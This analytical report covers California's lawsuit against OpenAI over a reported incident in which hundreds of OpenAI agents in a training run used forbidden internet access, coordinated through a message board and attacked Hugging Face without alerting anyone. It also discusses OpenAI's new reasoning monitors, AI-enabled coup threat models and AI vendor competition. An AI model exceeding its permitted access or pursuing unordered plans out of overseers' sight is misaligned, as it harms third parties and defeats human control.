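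California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, focusing on the company's own choices. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. This approach seems stronger because a court wouldn't have to decide what an agent intended. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has found, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026).

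OpenAI's record before the attack may hurt its defence. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

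Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation, so the number of agents could affect the penalty. OpenAI would owe $1.75 million if a court counted each of the 700 agents as a violation, or $2,500 if it counted the attack once. Neither amount would matter much to a company of its size, and Bonta's demand for monitoring and secure testing would probably affect it more.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its training and began moving risky work into more isolated environments with tighter limits on internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitoring, so that result benefits from hindsight.

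It is also training models with new exercises that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and teach it to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. These should make a repeat of this attack less likely, though a model can still respond badly to a situation the exercises don't cover.

For the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. About 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, so at that rate another 50 could join before the deadline. OpenAI wants serious cases to eventually trigger a shutdown automatically.

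## Anthropic's internal agents and OpenAI's break with Cursor

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working for OpenAI itself, not a customer. Anthropic also uses its model a good deal for its own work. In September 2026, it reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform. A company can also refuse to sell its model's work. In August, OpenAI told SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a popular programming tool that SpaceX had just bought.

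### Six agents for every employee

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the company's share prospectus. With 30,000 agents, that is nearly six per employee. If the agents run around the clock, their total hours are about 24 times those of 5,300 people working 40 hours a week. They don't necessarily do 24 times as much work, since an agent may spend an hour waiting for a program to finish or trying something an engineer would have rejected at once.

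Anthropic also reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, with people still supervising. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and a model used as a judge may overlook mistakes it would make itself. But if this bias was the same in both months, Claude's share still rose.

Leading research is also a stricter standard than writing code. Anthropic had said in June that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

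Despite all this activity, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. A formula known as Amdahl's law suggests why. If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*).

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time at all, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require removing half the work. This is only a rough guide, because Claude also helps people with the other 74%, and Anthropic's 26% figure may not correspond to a quarter of anyone's time.

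The Decoder reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June, so adding agents may only lengthen the queue of code awaiting review.

In its June report, Anthropic also imagined companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people still choose the direction, and it considers itself on this path. According to thezvi, Anthropic treats "closing the loop", or having AI build better AI, as the core of the business plan in its prospectus, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

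### Using a model before anyone else can

A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is ready, and sell it months later. Until then, competitors can't rent the model or train their own models on its answers.

Suppose the leading developer's unreleased model makes its research 35% faster, while a rival's older model makes the rival's research 20% faster. The leader gains 0.15 months on the rival each month, so a four-month lead would grow to almost six months in a year. If the leader sold the model, the rival's engineers might be able to use it too, and much of the advantage would disappear. The lead would also stop growing if the rival built an equally useful model.

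During a chip shortage, an internal agent uses capacity that a paying customer would have bought, so its true cost to the owner is the full price that customer would have paid. That is more than the running cost, because customers pay a markup. Anthropic has to decide every day how many of its chips to use for serving customers and how many for developing its next model.

A company that never released its best model would give up all this income. Anthropic could afford that for a while. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30 and spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At that rate, the money would pay for more than seven years of computing. But the newspaper also cites a New York Times tally of up to $807 billion in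 computing agreements over the coming decade, and at $80 billion a year the money would last 20 months. Anthropic therefore needs customers or investors to pay for its planned growth, and investors may accept secrecy more readily than customers do.

### Copies that replace the people a leader needs

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove a check on political leaders. Even a dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and these people can refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems can do their jobs, a leader no longer needs their cooperation.

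If an illegal order requires the help of 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. A thousand copies of one model offer much less protection because they are likely to respond similarly. None of the agents in the Hugging Face attack alerted a human.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

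- A leader openly replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to that leader.
- Someone secretly trains a loyalty into a model, which other organisations then use without knowing about it.
- A few people have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at tasks such as hacking, planning or designing weapons.

Keeping a model for internal use makes the last of these more likely. A company's chief executive might direct millions of expert copies while the government and every competitor have only an older model.

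The argument concerns much more capable systems than the ones Anthropic used in August, which still needed supervision. It also depends on the copies obeying orders. OpenAI's agents pursued a plan that nobody at the company had ordered, and a leader who replaced an army with agents like that would be taking a large risk. Private companies have no armies, so the danger seems greater in a government that has already automated its police or armed forces. But a company that supplies those forces with AI might be able to build a hidden loyalty into it.

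Their proposed safeguards include rules that forbid AI systems from helping with a coup, no matter who orders it. Developers would apply these rules to internal use, audit models for hidden loyalties, and secure them so that insiders can't tamper with training. They would also tell outsiders what their systems can do and how they use them, and share powerful capabilities among several parties so that no single leader has exclusive access.

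Sharing access makes it harder for one leader to dominate the others, but it conflicts with the security argument for a short customer list. One compromise is to let an outside body inspect the model and its usage records without receiving the weights.

Anthropic divides some of the power at the top between a trust and its founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, describes a trust of financially disinterested people who generally elect a majority of the directors. The seven founders control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. By thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

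This arrangement may protect the company's mission from impatient shareholders, but it does little to protect anyone from the founders. Board votes are also a slow way to control agents that can act within minutes. To prevent misuse by insiders, a company would need rules about who can instruct thousands of agents and someone independent to read the logs.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a programming agent that could compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar products from Microsoft and Google. Cursor let its customers choose among models, including OpenAI's, so the purchase made an OpenAI customer part of a direct competitor.

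On August 28, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to end its contract with Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed.

OpenAI's stated reason was distrust. It said Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI now both belong to SpaceX. OpenAI also said it had to ensure that customers followed its terms when using its forthcoming model, Astra.

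These are reasonable concerns about a competitor whose software would handle large amounts of OpenAI's output. SpaceX said in June that it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for months, and OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models. But the decision also suited OpenAI commercially, because programmers who left Cursor might choose Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the withdrawal turned access to models into "a competitive instrument".

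Even after the cutoff, programmers could have connected their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor or reached the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. OpenAI's output would still have passed through SpaceX's software, which weakens the argument that the cutoff was necessary to protect that output. But each programmer would have had a separate agreement with OpenAI or a cloud company, and OpenAI wouldn't have had to rely on SpaceX to supervise them.

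Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure" and that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor also offered other developers' models, so OpenAI risked sending those users to a competitor.

### The cutoff that didn't happen

On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build at the end of the month, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

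The agreement adds protections covering SpaceX's use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but the companies haven't explained how these work. They also haven't disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI solved a security problem, got a better price or simply wanted the sales.

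Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays two guesses from the news site TechCrunch, that OpenAI may have wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX may hope OpenAI will rent its data centres. Neither guess is confirmed, but the result suggests that OpenAI got more from threatening to leave than it expected to get from leaving.

### Windsurf had less time

Anthropic had done something similar to Windsurf, another programming tool, in 2025. After reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that his company got less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to save its limited compute for lasting customers.

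| | Windsurf, 2025 | Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the models | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Buyer of the tool | OpenAI, according to reports | SpaceX |
| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days |
| Main reasons given | The buyer was a competitor, and compute was scarce | The buyer's companies had broken contracts |
| Result | Claude returned after another company bought Windsurf | A new agreement before access ended |

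Windsurf lost access to Claude because of OpenAI's plan to buy the company, but the purchase was never completed. In July 2025, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the business. Claude soon became available in Windsurf again.

The length of notice makes a large difference to the customer. In 76 days, a company can test other models, negotiate and warn its users, but five days may be too short for any of this. The size of the customer's owner probably matters too. Cursor belonged to a company with a market value of $2.64 trillion in June, while Windsurf was a start-up that depended on Claude to attract programmers.

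Both refusals ended within months, but even a brief refusal can influence other companies. A start-up that builds its product on someone else's model now has to consider how the supplier will react if it sells itself to one of the supplier's competitors. To protect itself, the start-up may train its own model, which is expensive, or sell for less to a buyer the supplier likes.

### Customers who can leave

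The force of a supplier's threat to cut off a customer depends on the customer's alternatives. A tool that sends 5% of its traffic to one developer can probably redirect that traffic in a few days, but one that sends 80% may lose users before it finds a replacement. Open-weight models limit the damage, since the customer can always fall back on a model that is several months old.

Many businesses don't seem ready to switch AI vendors. The software company Zapier surveyed 500 American executives, and 47% said their business would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut down tomorrow, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. Zapier sells software that connects different services, so it benefits when businesses worry about depending on one vendor. But abrupt losses of access do happen. According to Jan Karstens, a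 technology executive quoted by ITPro, companies that had planned for the loss of a vendor barely noticed when Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, while the others had to scramble.

Customers do switch suppliers, and the most popular supplier changes over time. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in Ramp's data on American firms. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes partly to disappointing Claude models and a strong competitor in Astra. Its revenue still rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. These shifts and the autumn price war suggest that no single seller can set its terms without regard to competitors.

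Anthropic's largest customers also have some power. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, the top five provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, though none provided more than 10%. Revenue for that period was about $33 billion, so the five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each. In 2025, two customers each accounted for 12% of revenue.

At the same time, over 11,900 customers had spent at least $100,000 in the previous year, and about 250 had spent at least $10 million. A customer that spends $1.7 billion can demand a discount and a long notice period, but the accountant's office that pays for a hundred invoices has to accept the standard terms. It is protected mainly by its ability to switch to another seller.

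The Indian Express also reports that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, after accounting for those who had left or cut back. That means they found more uses for Claude, but it doesn't show that they were unable to leave. If Anthropic raised its prices sharply and customers stayed, that would be stronger evidence of lock-in.

### Suppliers with power over Anthropic

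Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude through their clouds, bill the customers and keep a fee. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

The fees have become a large expense. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), a Reuters story, calculates that cloud providers kept about 16 cents of each dollar of Anthropic's sales through them in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's fees to sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, while sales through the cloud providers came to about $7.8 billion. If the cloud providers received the entire increase, they kept at least 35 cents per dollar, but the figure may be lower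 because Anthropic has other sales partners.

The same companies supply the chips. Anthropic has promised to spend at least these amounts, whether or not it uses the capacity:

| Supplier | Minimum commitment | Also competes with Anthropic in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion through 2033 | Yes |
| Amazon | $110 billion through 2036 | Yes |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | Yes |

Anthropic has also agreed to pay SpaceX's AI unit up to $120.5 billion for computing capacity into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX is supplying Anthropic while its own Grok Build competes with Claude Code for programmers.

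These promises reduce Anthropic's power over its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company has to pay for the computers even if its customers leave. A seller with idle chips and a fixed bill has a strong reason to cut prices instead of refusing business. During a shortage, a seller can be more selective.

The cloud companies could use their position against Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. If chips are scarce, Amazon might prefer to use them for its own models, because it keeps all the revenue from those. But Amazon also owns roughly 9% of Anthropic, so it would lose money by damaging the company too much. The founders' special share prevents these investors from voting to take control, but it doesn't guarantee Anthropic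 access to chips.

### Does the market tend to monopoly?

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have argued that competition is fierce but may not last. In a 2023 paper on foundation models (large models that many kinds of software can use), they concluded that the market for the most capable ones tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company could supply everyone more cheaply than several could.

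The reason is the high cost of training. Suppose it costs $3 billion to train a leading model, and customers spend $20 billion in total on such models. A company with half the market spends 30 cents on training for each dollar of sales. A company with a tenth of the market spends $1.50 and loses money. If training costs then rise tenfold while the market only quadruples, the company with half the market spends 75 cents, and even a company with a third of the market loses money.

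Increasing returns to compute and the use of its own agents in research could help the leading company extend its lead. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra call this danger "market tipping", in which a temporary advantage becomes permanent. They also worry about vertical integration, where a company that sells models also controls the chips those models need or the products built on them.

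The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that one company has come to dominate the market. Anthropic's lead in business customers was new, its growth soon slowed, and open-weight models remained only months behind. But investors had given Anthropic a total of $141 billion, and few companies can raise that much. A market with four or five sellers can have low prices and still leave very few people in control of the best models.

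Competition between sellers also does little to limit internal use. Lawyers benefit if three companies compete to offer the cheapest contract summaries, but each company may still keep a much better model for itself. An antitrust authority that looked only at the prices of models on sale would miss this.

Korinek and Vipra want authorities to keep the market open to new companies and to stop a monopoly in models from spreading into the products built on them. A rule against discriminating between customers could have required OpenAI to keep serving Cursor on ordinary terms unless OpenAI had evidence of a breach. OpenAI would probably have answered that the earlier breaches by Musk's companies were enough evidence, and a regulator would have had to decide whether those breaches should count against Cursor under its new owner.
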